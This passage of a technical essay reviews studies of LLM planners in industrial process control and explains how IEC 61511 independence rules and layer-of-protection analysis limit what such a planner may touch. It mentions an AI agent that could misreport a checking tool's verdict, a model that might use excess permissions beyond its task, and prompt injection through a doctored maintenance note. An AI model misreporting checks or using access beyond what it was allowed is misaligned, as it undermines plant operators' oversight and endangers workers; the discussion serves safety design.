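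Setting up the checks is expensive. Vyas and colleagues expect the knowledge graph to be the largest cost of deployment. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* lists the documents that operators use when they handle a fault, including piping diagrams, control logic, procedures, simulation models and alarm logs. Software can extract some of this information, but people still have to review anything that affects safety. *AI for Control Systems* reports that some organisations already test their optimisation strategies on physics-based digital twins before writing setpoints, but that full twins "do not scale economically" across many assets. A refinery might therefore pay for a detailed twin of its hydrocracker and use only symbolic checks for its water treatment.

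### How symbolic checks did in tests

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, tested the loop on an abstract version of fault recovery. They generated random state machines, maps of numbered states with arrows for the permitted changes, and asked a model for a route from a faulty state to normal operation. The machines had 4 to 25 states and up to 300 arrows. The paper's abstract gives a total of 180 machines, but its tables list ten sizes with 20 machines each, which makes 200. The loop checked each step of a proposed route against the map, reported any forbidden step and allowed up to five retries.

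| Model | Valid at the first attempt | Valid within five retries | Average time on the largest machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80–100% | 100% | 4.3 seconds |
| GPT-4o mini | 70–100% | 100% | 3.0 seconds |
| Llama 3.2, a small open model | 25–95% | 30–95% | 36.9 seconds |

The ranges cover the ten machine sizes. The two OpenAI models sometimes proposed a forbidden step, but the check caught it and they found a valid route after one or two retries. Retrying helped Llama much less. Most of its retries repeated routes it had already tried, although its prompts included instructions to avoid them. All three models date from 2024, so a current one would probably do better on the first attempt.

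The task behind the perfect score did not need a language model. The map was complete, and an ordinary search algorithm always finds the shortest route through a map of 25 states in a fraction of a second. Vyas and colleagues themselves advise against using the framework wherever a set of rules already covers the problem. The random machines did not test the harder part of dealing with a real fault, which is working out which arrows the fault has removed from the map.

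Schall (2026), in *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, worked with something closer to a plant. The reference for the checks is the piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID), the drawing that shows the vessels, valves and instruments and how the pipes connect them. The language model only observes and proposes. Fixed programs then check four things:

- whether the named item exists
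- whether it can be actuated at all, as a valve can and a thermometer cannot
- whether the action fits the position the item takes when it fails
- what the action would affect downstream

Each scenario also has its own list of forbidden actions.

Schall tested the validator on five synthetic scenarios. Three came from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control researchers have used as a shared test problem since 1993, and the others were a reactor and a dryer. Schall first gave the validator 43 proposals crafted to test it, and it caught every fault it was built to catch. Schall then did 50 runs with real language-model output. The models proposed unsafe actions in 10 to 70 percent of runs, depending on the scenario, and the validator again caught every invalid proposal "in the covered categories".

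A fixed rule catches every case it describes unless the program has a bug, so the perfect score mainly shows that the program works. It doesn't measure how many dangerous proposals fall outside the rules, or how many good proposals the validator rejects, since a validator that refused everything would also miss nothing. The 10 to 70 percent figure is more useful because it shows that, without any check, these models would have sent a plant unsafe commands in a large share of runs. Fairly simple rules were enough to stop the ones they covered.

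### How simulation checks did in tests

Vyas and Mercangöz also tried continuous control on real equipment. They used two small laboratory heaters, with a fan blowing on one to imitate a fault. The model chose the power of both heaters to hold their average temperature at a setpoint. One check tested whether a proposal would bring the average closer to the setpoint, and another tested whether the power was between 0 and 0.3 watts.

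On the physical heaters, GPT-3.5 had an average error of 1.03, against 0.76 for a conventional PID controller. On a digital twin of the heaters, the errors were 0.62 and 0.21. According to the abstract, the model's performance was similar to PID, which is fair for the physical heaters, but on the twin its error was about three times as large as the PID controller's. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-3.5 on the twin, and the small open models did worse still.

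On the physical heaters, the model took 34 seconds on average to make a decision, and up to 73, although each setting was supposed to run for only 30. The heaters stayed at their old power while the model was working, so by the time it retried, the temperatures no longer matched those in its earlier reasoning. This led to further rejections and delay. In the simulation, the researchers paused the heaters until the answer arrived. Operators can't pause a fired heater, so the software should read the plant's state again before it carries out an accepted proposal, as the acceptance step in NE 178 does.

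The experiment supports checking proposals with a real simulation instead of asking the model to predict the outcome. In one comparison, the proper calculation showed a heater warming by about half a degree between the 3-second and 30-second marks, but the model predicted 3.7 degrees. In another case, the model gave both heaters the same power although one was already hotter, which overheated the hotter one.

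Two features of the set-up would be unacceptable in a plant. First, language-model agents passed on the results of some of the checks. The agent for the power limit, for example, was told to repeat the verdict of a checking tool, so it could in principle report "true" when the tool had found a violation. The checking program should send its verdict straight to the program that writes the setpoint. Second, when the attempts ran out, the system applied the best action it had found so far or, in the state-machine test, kept the last route. The paper's description of the method specifies a conservative fallback or a human operator at that point, which is the right design, but the experiments did not test it.

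Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, ran a much more thorough test of a simulation check, although on a simulated plant, a distillation column that separates two liquids by boiling. Every five minutes, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash sets the purity targets for the top and bottom products. Before a target takes effect, a program copies the state of the column, simulates the next 30 minutes and tests the result against nine limits. If the simulated column breaks one, the program blocks the proposal and keeps the last accepted target. Rosenthal traces the idea to the Simplex architecture, an older design in which a simple, trusted mechanism bounds a complex controller that is not fully trusted.

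In the column, the check could not detect one type of error in advance. When the feed flow rose by 20 percent and purity slipped, the model was supposed to hold its original target. In 6 of 10 unchecked runs at one operating point, it instead treated the disturbed purity as the new target and kept following it away from the specification. The sequence of steps was dangerous, but the early ones still passed with the check in place, because it tested one proposal at a time and each kept the column within all nine limits for the next 30 minutes.

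The program started blocking proposals once the drift had gone far enough, which reduced the 95th percentile of the standard measure of accumulated error from 11.46 to 0.774. But by then the last accepted target had drifted too, so the fallback held the column at a wrong value. None of the runs that Rosenthal examined for recovery returned to the specification within the hour. Adding one sentence to the prompt to clarify the target removed the drift in all ten runs. A validator could also catch this particular drift earlier by comparing each proposal with the original specification as well as with the previous proposal.

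The check also blocked much more than it needed to. Of 1,839 proposals, it rejected 590. In 534 of these cases, the cause was that the required purity of 99 percent was also the upper safety limit. Normal control carried the purity over that limit by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the program counted this as a violation. Sorted by their effect, the 590 rejections look like this:

| Effect of the rejection | Number |
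|---|---|
| Replaced an off-target proposal with the correct target | 318 |
| Blocked the correct target and replaced it with itself | 221 |
| Ended the run, because there was no earlier accepted target to use | 51 |

Fifty of the 51 ended runs came from a single operating point, where the correct target failed the check and the column could not start. In a real plant, people might well switch off a validator like this. Rosenthal's first remedy is to set the operating target slightly inside the safety limit, which requires whoever writes the limits to know how the controllers normally behave.

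Even so, the column often ran better with the check than without it. In three of the five scenarios at the normal operating point, the program rejected 11 of the model's 12 proposals in every run, so the model had almost no effect on the column, and the purity error was equal to or lower than without the check. Likewise, in the paper's wider comparison, a conventional predictive controller did about ten times better than the unchecked model at holding the column steady against disturbances. But the model did nearly three times better than the controller when the column had to reach its targets from an unusual starting point. A plant that follows these results would leave steady operation to conventional control and use a planner only when conditions change a lot.

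### Fixed logic that settles conflicts

A validator examines a finished proposal. In *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, Nogueira and Skogestad (2026) instead limit what any one model can decide by giving each control loop its own model, which receives only that loop's measured quantity, setpoint and priority. When the models disagree, fixed selectors choose between them.

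Process engineers have long used selectors with ordinary controllers. A MIN selector passes on the lowest of the values it receives, and a MAX selector the highest. On the heater, one model might propose opening the fuel valve to 60 percent to reach the outlet temperature, while another proposes no more than 40 percent to protect the tubes. A MIN selector sends 40 percent to the valve. Persuasive text from the first model cannot change this, because the selector only compares numbers.

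Nogueira and Skogestad tested the design on the ventilation of a dairy barn, in a four-day scenario with weather from different seasons. The models were copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, which is small enough to run offline on a consumer graphics card. They made a decision every five minutes, each with a written reason that could go into an operating log.

The selectors resolve every conflict predictably, but whether the result is safe depends on their inputs. If the model that protects the tubes wrongly output 80 percent, the MIN selector would pass on the other model's 60 percent, and the tubes could overheat. Adding a fixed upper limit as another input to the selector would help, because that limit would not depend on any model.

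The paper also tests a second version, in which another language model, Claude, takes over settling conflicts. That may be more flexible, but it gives up the design's main advantage unless the fixed selectors can still override Claude. A cow barn with a decision every five minutes is also an easier place to test this than a fired heater, because conditions change more slowly and there is far less flammable material.

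### Errors that the planner and the validator share

In the notation at the start of this section, the plant state x and the knowledge graph K appear in both the line that builds the prompt and the line that checks the answer. If either is wrong, the same error may lead the model to propose a harmful action and the validator to accept it.

The misleading flow reading at Martinez could have caused errors in both a planner and a simulation used to check its proposal. The reading would have indicated no need to cut the fuel, and the simulation would have predicted enough cooling. A P&ID check would have found nothing wrong with the proposal. The high tube temperatures could have revealed the problem, but only if someone had written a check that compared them with the flow reading.

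Existing tests provide little evidence about this risk, because most of them use a simulator built to match the plant. In the reactor that Vyas and colleagues provide, the simulated plant is its own digital twin. Rosenthal copies the simulated column exactly, except that the feed stays constant during the 30-minute forecast. A twin of a real plant has errors such as wrong heat-transfer figures, an outdated valve or a missing pipe. In Vyas and Mercangöz's tests on heaters, the same type of PID controller had an error 3.6 times larger on the hardware than on the twin, which gives a rough idea of the difference. Some of the extra error came from changing room conditions, the sort of thing that twins leave out.

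Engineers can reduce the overlap by giving the validator a separate sensor for the most important measurements, setting the simulated limits tighter than the real ones, and rejecting proposals when the twin's recent predictions have been wrong. The last measure is probably the most useful for unfamiliar faults because it doesn't require a list of what might go wrong, but it works only after the twin's predictions have visibly diverged from the plant's behavior.

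An error can also enter before any check begins, when the model translates a person's request into commands. In *LLM-Enhanced Human-in-the-Loop MPC* (Pershing, Stone and colleagues, 2026), an operator used plain English to adjust a controller for two small laboratory heaters, and approved every change before it took effect. In one test, the operator asked the system to keep a temperature between 38 and 42 °C and the heater between 20 and 70 percent. The model turned this into four correctly formed commands, and all of them took effect. The heater stayed within its range, but the temperature briefly went above 42 °C. The controller treats heater limits as absolute but only applies a penalty when a temperature limit is crossed, so the approved commands did not impose the strict temperature limit that the request seemed to describe.

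Formal methods can prove that a controller meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the intended task. In *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (Bayat, Abate and colleagues, 2025), a language model translates a written task into a formal specification, and conventional software builds a controller that provably meets it. A second model looks for mismatches between the text and the specification. On tasks that require reaching a target while avoiding forbidden regions, the success rate rose from 20 percent with a language model alone to 80 percent with this method. But if the first model leaves out a forbidden region and the second overlooks the omission, the controller can meet the specification and still enter that region.

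### Why a validator cannot replace the safety system

Any planner that can send commands to a plant should have a validator. Schall's rules stopped unsafe proposals that appeared in up to 70 percent of runs, and Rosenthal's check cut the worst errors by a factor of about 15. By blocking bad commands, a validator also reduces how often the safety system has to act, which affects the risk calculation.

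A validator only checks what the planner proposes, so it can't catch a failure of the heater's pump, a stuck valve, a blocked tube or an operator who opens the wrong bypass. The low-flow trip responds to the flow itself, whatever caused it to drop. A plant that removed the trip because its planner had a good validator would lose its protection against most of the failures the trip was there for.

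A validator is also a poor last defence against the planner. An independent protection layer has to work regardless of what caused the event or what the other safeguards do. A typical validator uses the planner's sensor readings and records, and may run on the same computer, so one bad database update could cause errors in both. IEC 61511 also limits how much risk reduction a plant may claim for software in its control system. Vyas and colleagues give the model no authority to execute anything, keep interlocks, safety instrumented systems and operator procedures in place above it, and do not ask for an exception to these requirements.

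They also warn of prompt injection, in which text that the model reads, such as a doctored maintenance note, contains instructions that change its behaviour. A fixed validator helps because it checks only the proposed action, not the text that led to it. It stops helping if the same text can get into the knowledge graph, or if whoever tampered with the note can change the limits. The low-flow trip does not use maintenance notes, and the planner should have no connection that could alter the trip.

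Engineers could in principle remove these weaknesses by giving the validator its own sensors and computer, reducing it to a few fixed rules, and letting it shut off the fuel whenever the flow is low, whether or not the planner has proposed anything. The validator would then be a second safety instrumented system, in addition to the one the heater already has.

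## What IEC 61511 requires to be independent

The current text of IEC 61511 dates from 2016, before today's language models existed, so it has no rules specifically for planners. Its rules on independence still determine most of what a planner may share with a plant's protections. They cover equipment whose failure could start an accident or stop a protection from acting. A planner that sets the heater's flow could start an accident and, if engineers connect it badly, could also stop a protection from acting.

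The full 2003 edition is public because India adopted IEC's text unchanged as a national standard. Only the opening pages of the 2016 edition are free, but Marszal of Kenexis has read many of its clauses aloud on the company's podcast. The editions mostly agree, though some clause numbers differ.

### The layers in order

Both editions include a diagram that engineers call the onion, with the process at the centre and the layers of protection around it.

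| Layer | What it contains | On the fired heater |
|---|---|---|
| Control and monitoring | The BPCS, monitoring systems and operators' routine supervision | The flow and temperature loops, and a planner that sets the flow |
| Prevention | Alarms with corrective action by an operator, the SIS, and mechanical protection | The tube-temperature alarm, the low-flow trip and the relief valve |
| Mitigation | Systems that limit the harm after a release | Fire detectors that start a water spray |
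| Plant emergency response | Evacuation procedures and the site's fire brigade | Site firefighters |
| Community emergency response | Public warnings and outside fire services | The town's fire service |

The protections in the prevention layer usually act one after another. A slide in Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511 1* (2017) shows a rising measurement that first reaches the alarm level, then the SIS trip level, then the level at which the mechanical device acts. This order is typical but not required, and IEC notes in the 2003 edition that the onion diagram implies no hierarchy.

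A planner and its validator belong in the innermost layer because they help run the plant. They can fail without causing an accident as long as the outer layers do not depend on them. Minimum fire is harder to place because the BPCS carries it out to prevent an accident rather than to run the plant.

### Separating control from safety

Clause 11.2.4 sets the basic rule in both editions for any plant whose BPCS does not itself meet IEC 61511, which is nearly every plant. In the 2016 version, as Marszal of Kenexis reads it out, designers must keep the SIS separate from and independent of the BPCS to the extent needed to preserve the SIS's safety integrity. The 2003 wording is similar but applies the requirement to the design of the BPCS.

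Neither edition requires complete separation. Two notes allow the systems to exchange operating information, and to share devices if a BPCS failure cannot compromise a safety function. Marszal calls this "backpedaling", and engineers have to judge each connection individually.

A plant could instead build its whole control system to IEC 61511 and drop the separation. Marszal sees virtually no reason to do so, because every setpoint change would then need formal approval and paperwork. A planner that revises setpoints all day would be unworkable in such a plant.

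The 61508 Association's industry guide *Integrated and Separate* (2017) gives five reasons to separate the BPCS from the SIS. One is that engineers change the BPCS far more often than the SIS and need to do so freely. This reason is stronger with a planner, because its prompts, limits and model version may all change within months. If the SIS is truly separate, none of these changes should require engineers to requalify the low-flow trip.

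Clause 11.2.2 applies when a SIS also performs non-safety functions. Any hardware or software that can impair a SIF, in normal or fault conditions, counts as part of the SIS and must meet the requirements for the highest safety integrity level (SIL) among the SIFs it can affect. A SIL is one of four grades of reliability required of a SIF, with SIL 4 the most demanding.

Suppose engineers add a routine to the heater's safety PLC that reads the planner's target flow and calculates the trip limit from it. If the planner set a very low target, the limit would drop too, and the trip might not act. The routine would therefore have to meet the trip's SIL. The planner would arguably have to meet it as well, because the routine uses its target flow.

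Applying the clause to a program outside the SIS is an inference, but a note in IEC's 2003 edition supports it. Under that note, adequate independence means that neither a failure of the non-safety functions nor programming access to them can cause a dangerous failure of a SIF. This is also a good test for coding assistants. The low-flow trip should still work however badly an assistant rewrites the heater's control program.

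### Shared sensors and valves

Clause 11.2.10 restricts the use of one device for both control and safety. In IEC's 2003 wording, the control system and a SIF may not share a device if its failure would upset the control system and so place a demand on the SIF (an event that requires the SIF to act). Sharing is still allowed if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. Marszal of Kenexis expects a numerical analysis that uses a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident.

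The heater shows why the rule exists. Suppose the flow loop and the low-flow trip share one meter, which sticks at a high reading. The loop closes the control valve to reduce the apparent excess, so the real flow falls and the tubes heat up. The trip does not act because the meter still reads high, so a single fault has both caused the demand on the trip and disabled it. A planner that reads the same meter might make matters worse by reducing the flow further.

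With two meters, the planner may read both, which is useful because a disagreement between them reveals a fault. But if the planner uses the SIS meter to choose the flow, that meter becomes a control device too, and the original problem returns even though the pipework hasn't changed. One solution is to use the SIS reading only to block proposals, so that a low reading is enough to reject a cut in flow but a high reading is not enough to approve one.

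The same reasoning applies to valves. If the trip relied on the fuel control valve and that valve stuck open, the heater would overheat and the trip could not stop the fuel. A separate shutoff valve avoids this. It usually serves several SIFs, such as those for high fuel-gas pressure and low air flow, and clause 11.2.3 requires a shared valve to meet the highest SIL among them. A planner can influence the control valve through its loop but does not need to command the shutoff valve.

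### The limit of 10

Minimum fire serves the same purpose as a safety function but uses control equipment, and clause 9.3.2 of the 2016 edition limits how much risk reduction a plant can claim for it. According to Marszal of Kenexis, the risk reduction claimed for a BPCS protection layer must be "less than or equal to 10". The plant must therefore assume that the layer fails at least once in every ten times it is needed.

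The equivalent clause in the IEC's 2003 edition (9.4.2) reads "below 10". The newer wording therefore permits a claim of exactly 10, the figure engineers had used in risk calculations since the early 1990s. A plant that wants to claim more than 10 has to build the equipment to the standard's requirements, which in practice makes it a safety system.

The factor of 10 is a maximum, and minimum fire qualifies for it only if its flow meter, controller and fuel valve are reliable enough and the plant tests them often enough. Having a planner supervise minimum fire does not raise this limit. The same limit applies to a validator that runs in the control system, even if, like Schall's, it catches every bad proposal that its rules cover.

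### The tests for an independent protection layer

Marszal of Kenexis lists seven tests that a safeguard must pass before a plant may count it as an independent protection layer. The factor of 10 covers the two that concern how dependably the safeguard works. The table applies the other five to minimum fire and to a planner that a plant might want to count as a safeguard.

| Test | Minimum fire, with a planner setting the flow | The planner itself |
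|---|---|---|
| Specific: designed to prevent this particular event | Passes, because it acts on low flow | Doubtful, because it handles many tasks |
| Independent of the cause and of the other layers | Fails if it uses the meter that caused the upset, or if the planner can alter its settings | Fails whenever its own error was the cause |
| Auditable: the plant can test it and keep records | Passes if the plant tests the meter and valve on schedule | Difficult, because the same input can produce different answers |
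| Secure against tampering | Passes if only authorised engineers can change it | Weak, because text that the model reads can change its behaviour |
| Subject to management of change: someone reviews each alteration first | Passes if the plant reviews every edit | Fails if a supplier updates the model without notice |

A planner does badly on these tests even if its advice is usually good. A plant can still benefit from that advice, but should not count the planner as a protection layer when calculating whether the heater is safe enough.

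Minimum fire does not automatically qualify either. Marszal said in January 2025 that plants' documentation of protections outside the SIS had been "hit or miss". His committee was then preparing a separate standard, ISA 84.91.03, to make companies document and test every instrumented protection they rely on. Before connecting a planner, a plant should check that minimum fire exists as described and worked in a recent test.

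### How many roles the control system may play

Engineers usually count layers with a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which follows one accident scenario from its cause, through each safeguard, to the harm. The BPCS can appear several times in one scenario. A failed BPCS control loop may cause the low flow, and the BPCS may also display the alarm and carry out minimum fire.

Clause 9.3.4 of the 2016 edition limits how many protection layers a plant may claim from the basic process control system (BPCS). The plant may claim at most one if the BPCS causes the event, and at most two if something else causes it. The 2003 edition's clause on the BPCS has no such limit, and IEC lists the expanded requirements for BPCS layers among the main changes of 2016.

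Marszal of Kenexis works through the first two of these cases on a heater. The third applies his reasoning to a planner.

| Cause of the low flow | Role the BPCS already plays | BPCS layers the plant may claim |
|---|---|---|
| The pump fails, and its switch is out in the field | None | Two: minimum fire and the tube-temperature alarm |
| The flow control loop fails | The cause | One: the alarm, since minimum fire probably uses the loop's own flow meter |
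| The planner sets the flow too low | The cause, on a cautious reading | One: minimum fire or the alarm |

The low-flow trip is outside this count because it belongs to the SIS.

A note to IEC's definition of the BPCS includes all the devices necessary for the process to operate as desired, and a planner that the plant relies on to set its flow fits that description. A plant might still dispute the third case, because the definition also says that the BPCS responds to signals from the process, from operators and from "other programmable systems". A planner could be one of those other systems, and the controller that carried out its bad setpoint did not fail, so on this reading the plant could claim both layers.

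The cautious reading is also better for a practical reason. The same controller handles the planner's setpoint, runs minimum fire and raises the alarm, so a fault in it could affect all three.

If the plant claimed a validator as its one control-system layer against a bad setpoint, it could no longer claim minimum fire or the alarm. Minimum fire would be the better choice because it responds to the actual flow, while the validator responds only to the proposed setpoint.

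New wiring can also change how many layers a plant may claim. Marszal's pump example depends on a manual switch in the field. If a plant connects its pumps to the DCS so that a planner can start the spare, the DCS can also stop a pump by mistake. In that scenario the BPCS is the cause, and the plant may claim only one layer instead of two.

### Common-cause failure

The limit of two roles exists because of common-cause failures, in which one event disables several protections at once. Even well-separated functions in a control system usually share its central processor, so they can fail together.

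An example with invented figures shows the effect. The shared processor fails on 0.2 percent of the occasions when a protection needs it, and the separate parts of each layer fail on 8 percent. The chance that every layer fails is then roughly

*two layers: 0.002 + 0.08² = 0.0084, a risk reduction of about 119*

*three layers: 0.002 + 0.08³ = 0.0025, a risk reduction of about 398*

Two layers that each reduce risk by a factor of 10 would together reduce it by a factor of 100, and the equipment achieves this. Three would reach 1,000, but the shared processor alone keeps the total below 500. Marszal of Kenexis reports the same pattern from his own fault trees. Two layers that share only a processor can reach 100, but adding a third does not bring the total to 1,000.

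The result holds only if everything else is separate. Clause 9.3.5 requires each BPCS layer to be independent enough of the cause and of the other layer to support the claimed risk reduction. Marszal's rule of thumb is to use separate sensors, input and output cards, and valves or other final devices. The clause's notes also mention other things the layers might share, such as networks, program databases, engineering tools and operator screens.

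A planner with write access to both layers would be another part they share, and probably a less reliable one than the processor. If its changes left both minimum fire and the alarm ineffective in 5 percent of cases, the pair could not reduce the risk by more than a factor of 20, however good the instruments were. The planner should therefore have no access to the limits or logic of either layer, even though both are in the BPCS.

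Many control systems have a hot backup, a second controller that takes over when the first one fails. Under a note to clause 9.3.5, the backup does not count as independent, because the two controllers share parts and a failure may go undetected. Marszal adds that the backup only helps if the system detects that something is wrong. A bad setpoint from a planner looks like a valid instruction, so the backup would carry it out too.

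Clause 9.4 extends the assessment to all the protection layers. Engineers have to consider how independent the layers are, how much they differ in design, how physically separate they are, and what could disable several of them at once or one together with the BPCS. The process itself can cause such failures, even when the software is separate. Two flow meters with separate connections to the same pipe can both plug with the same dirt, and deposits that plug the sensors of an SIS may also plug a relief valve.

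People can also be a common cause of failure. The 61508 Association warns that in closely integrated systems the same person or team may engineer and maintain both control and safety. A coding assistant raises the same concern. If it writes the heater's control program and trip logic from the same mistaken description, both may contain the error, even though they run in separate controllers. Plants that use an assistant for the BPCS have good reason not to use it for the safety program, or at least to have different people specify and test that program without it.

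### Writing to the safety system

Most data travels from the SIS to the control system, including the SIS's health, its readings and whether it has tripped. Marszal of Kenexis said in a November 2025 episode that the main items sent the other way are bypasses, resets and information about the state of the plant, such as the current step of a batch.

Clause 11.7.4.1 of the 2016 edition requires that a failure of a communication interface not impair the SIS's ability to reach or maintain a safe state. Clause 11.7.1.5 of the 2003 edition also requires the operator interface to prevent changes to the SIS program. Under the same clause, if the BPCS has to send safety information to the SIS, the plant should use a system that allows writing only to specific variables and should confirm that the SIS received the right selection. A note adds that incorrect information from the BPCS must not compromise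 safety.

Random faults are one reason for the confirmation. Marszal's example is a cosmic ray that flips a bit in the control system's memory and creates a command that nobody gave. In modern systems, the control system sends a request, the SIS repeats it back, and the control system confirms it, so a single flipped bit cannot complete the exchange.

Rockwell Automation's *HMI Considerations in Safety Systems*, a manufacturer's manual, requires an operator to confirm that a change is valid before the safety loop accepts it. This exchange does not protect against a planner's bad decision, because a planner that wrongly requested a reset could also confirm it. Rockwell Automation also instructs developers to limit the operator screen's access to the data points it needs. A planner should have no write access to those points, and a person should give the confirmation.

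After a trip, clause 11.2.7 of the 2003 edition requires the SIS to keep the process in its safe state until a reset, unless its specification provides otherwise. If the trip was caused by low flow, a planner instructed to restore production might propose a reset before anyone knows why the flow dropped. The planner can reasonably list what the operator should check first, but it should not send the reset.

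The plant-state information is easier to overlook. Marszal describes a batch process that needs a high-temperature trip in step two but not in step three, so the step number decides whether the trip is active. A planner allowed to start step three could then switch off the trip without writing to the SIS. Engineers therefore need to check which SIS inputs the planner is allowed to change. If the step number is one of them, the SIS should verify it against its own measurements or require an operator's confirmation.

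The safety engineering workstation has much wider access, since engineers use it to write and load the safety program. Clause 11.7.3.1 of the 2016 edition requires that a workstation failure not affect any SIF, which may mean disconnecting the workstation during normal operation. According to Marszal of Kenexis, the manuals of many high-grade safety PLCs permit a permanent connection. Without such an assurance from the maker, the plant has to unplug the workstation, but he says people ignore this rule "all the time". Any AI assistant on that computer may be able to use the engineer's access, so it is safest not to install one.

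### Integrated control and safety systems

Separation was easy to see when the control and safety systems were different boxes from different suppliers. Many plants now buy both as an integrated control and safety system, in which the two share a network, workstation or vendor platform. The 61508 Association distinguishes four arrangements. The last column of the table covers a planner connected to the control side.

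| Arrangement | What control and safety share | What keeps the planner out of the SIS |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing | The absence of any connection |
| Interfaced | A simple data link | The few messages that the link can carry |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes an engineering workstation | Firewalls, user accounts and access settings |
| Common | The same logic solver, and sometimes the same equipment rack | Divisions inside the controller |

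In 2017, the Association found that integrated systems were increasingly prevalent but that there were still few common systems. BSI (2025), the British standards body, also describes industrial and office technology as increasingly integrated. In its 2020 report on the changes to the standard, IEC explains that the 2016 edition had to address a trend towards sharing automation systems across several safety functions. IEC does not encourage plants in that report to put safety and non-safety functions in one system.

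Integration has a serious engineering case. Two suppliers will probably design their products differently, which gives some assurance against common-cause failure, but nobody may have checked how different the designs are. A single supplier can analyse the shared causes explicitly, use different hardware and software for the two sides, and have an outside body certify the result. The supplier also usually provides the three-message exchange. Marszal of Kenexis points out that with older or general-purpose equipment, the plant has to program this exchange in the DCS, the SIS and the operator screens. A well-tested product may be safer than code the plant writes itself.

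The main objection to an integrated system is that separation depends on configuration. A wrong permission in the control system has no effect on an air-gapped SIS, but in an integrated system it might give a control-side account access to safety data or even the safety program. The 61508 Association accepts that cybersecurity risk rises with integration and that a shared workstation normally relies on access protection to prevent accidental changes. Certification provides evidence about the product, but it cannot guarantee that a contractor will set up every account correctly years later.

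A planner makes this objection more important. It needs to read a wide range of data, often through a dedicated account whose permissions engineers later extend. An ordinary program may never use excess permissions, but a language model that can choose its own actions might try them while looking for a way to complete its task.

This does not rule out integrated systems. The Association notes that they can keep separate controllers and input equipment, put the SIS in its own network zone behind a firewall, and use a dedicated safety workstation. A plant with a planner should do all of these and send data to the planner over a one-way link. A common system is much less suitable for a planner, because control and safety programs may run on the same processor and the plant has to rely on internal divisions that its engineers can hardly inspect.

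### What must stay outside the planner's reach

Letting a planner read data from the safety system is mostly harmless and often useful, provided the data leaves by a route that cannot carry commands back. Some of the standard's protections against changes to the system are firm rules, but others allow exceptions that an engineer could justify for a conventional program. The conclusion that a planner should not get those exceptions is inferred from the rules on independence.

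The independence requirement for manual shutdown is one of the firmer ones. Clause 11.2.8 of the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 requires a manual means, such as an emergency stop button, of operating the final elements independently of the logic solver, unless the safety specification directs otherwise. An operator who distrusts both the planner and the safety PLC can then stop the heater.

The argument for keeping hardwired trips independent depends on their simplicity. According to Wolters Kluwer (2017), engineers could completely determine and predict how early hardwired safety functions would behave under fault conditions. Adding a planner-operated relay to such a circuit for convenience would end that predictability.

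| Protection | What the planner may read | What it may not change | Requirement or inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIS sensors | Measurements and fault status | Range, calibration or any other setting | Requirement: clause 11.6.4 (2003) write-protects smart sensors unless a safety review allows otherwise. Refusing the planner that exception is an inference. |
| SIS logic solver | Status, diagnostics and trip records | The program, inputs, resets or bypasses | Requirement for the program: clause 11.7.1.5 (2003) bars changes through the operator interface. The ban on resets and bypasses by a planner is an inference. |
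| SIS final elements | Valve position and test results | Commands to the fuel shutoff valve, or its settings | Inference: clause 11.2.10 restricts sharing but permits it after analysis. |
| Trip settings | The low-flow limit and the time delay | Either value, or the choice between preset values | Inference: a note to clause 11.7.1.5 (2003) lets operators select settings for different batch recipes. |
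| Hardwired trips | Whether the circuit has tripped, through a separate contact | The circuit, its power supply or anything wired into it | Inference from the independence rules in clause 9.4 (2016). |
| Relief devices | Set pressure, inspection records and whether the valve has lifted | Set pressure, isolation valves or inspection dates | Inference from clause 9.4 (2016). |
| Manual shutdown | Whether someone has used it | The button, its circuit or the reset afterwards | Requirement for independence from the logic solver: clause 11.2.8 (2003). Keeping the planner out of the circuit is an inference. |
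| Safety engineering workstation | Reports that an engineer exports | Programs, accounts or access settings; it should not be able to log in | Requirement that a failure not affect any SIF: clause 11.7.3.1 (2016). The ban on logging in is an inference. |

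## How a planner's errors change the risk calculation

A planner that cannot touch the heater's low-flow trip can still make an accident more likely, because every bad setpoint that gets through is one more time the trip has to work. Engineers can estimate the increase with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The heater figures below, including the failure rates and the company's risk target, are illustrative.

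### From cause to accident

LOPA starts with the frequency of the initiating event, such as a pump failure. It multiplies this by each layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the layer fails when the plant needs it:

*accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …*

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently of the cause and of each other.

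Suppose the heater's pump stops once a year. Minimum fire, which has its own flow meter, fails on one occasion in ten, so the trip faces one demand in ten years. If the trip has a PFD of 0.0044, then

*1 per year × 0.1 × 0.0044 = 0.00044 tube ruptures per year*

This is about once every 2,300 years for a single heater, or once every 23 years for a company with a hundred heaters. The tube-temperature alarm, which the example leaves out, would lower the frequency.

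The company then compares the result with the highest frequency it will tolerate. According to Marszal of Kenexis, some countries set numerical limits for fatal accidents that affect people outside the plant, while the United States leaves the decision to the companies. If this company tolerates 0.0005 ruptures a year, the trip must reduce the risk by a factor of at least 200. The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the PFD, so the trip achieves about 228 and meets the requirement.

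IEC groups these values into safety integrity levels. The last column is for functions that face frequent demands.

| Level | PFD | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | Above 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | Above 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | Above 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
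| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | Above 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

Each SIL band covers a tenfold range of risk reduction, so the SIL alone is an imprecise target. Marszal of Kenexis points out that if a LOPA calls for a risk reduction factor of 250, a function that achieves 101 is in the SIL 2 band but is not good enough.

### Where the trip's PFD comes from

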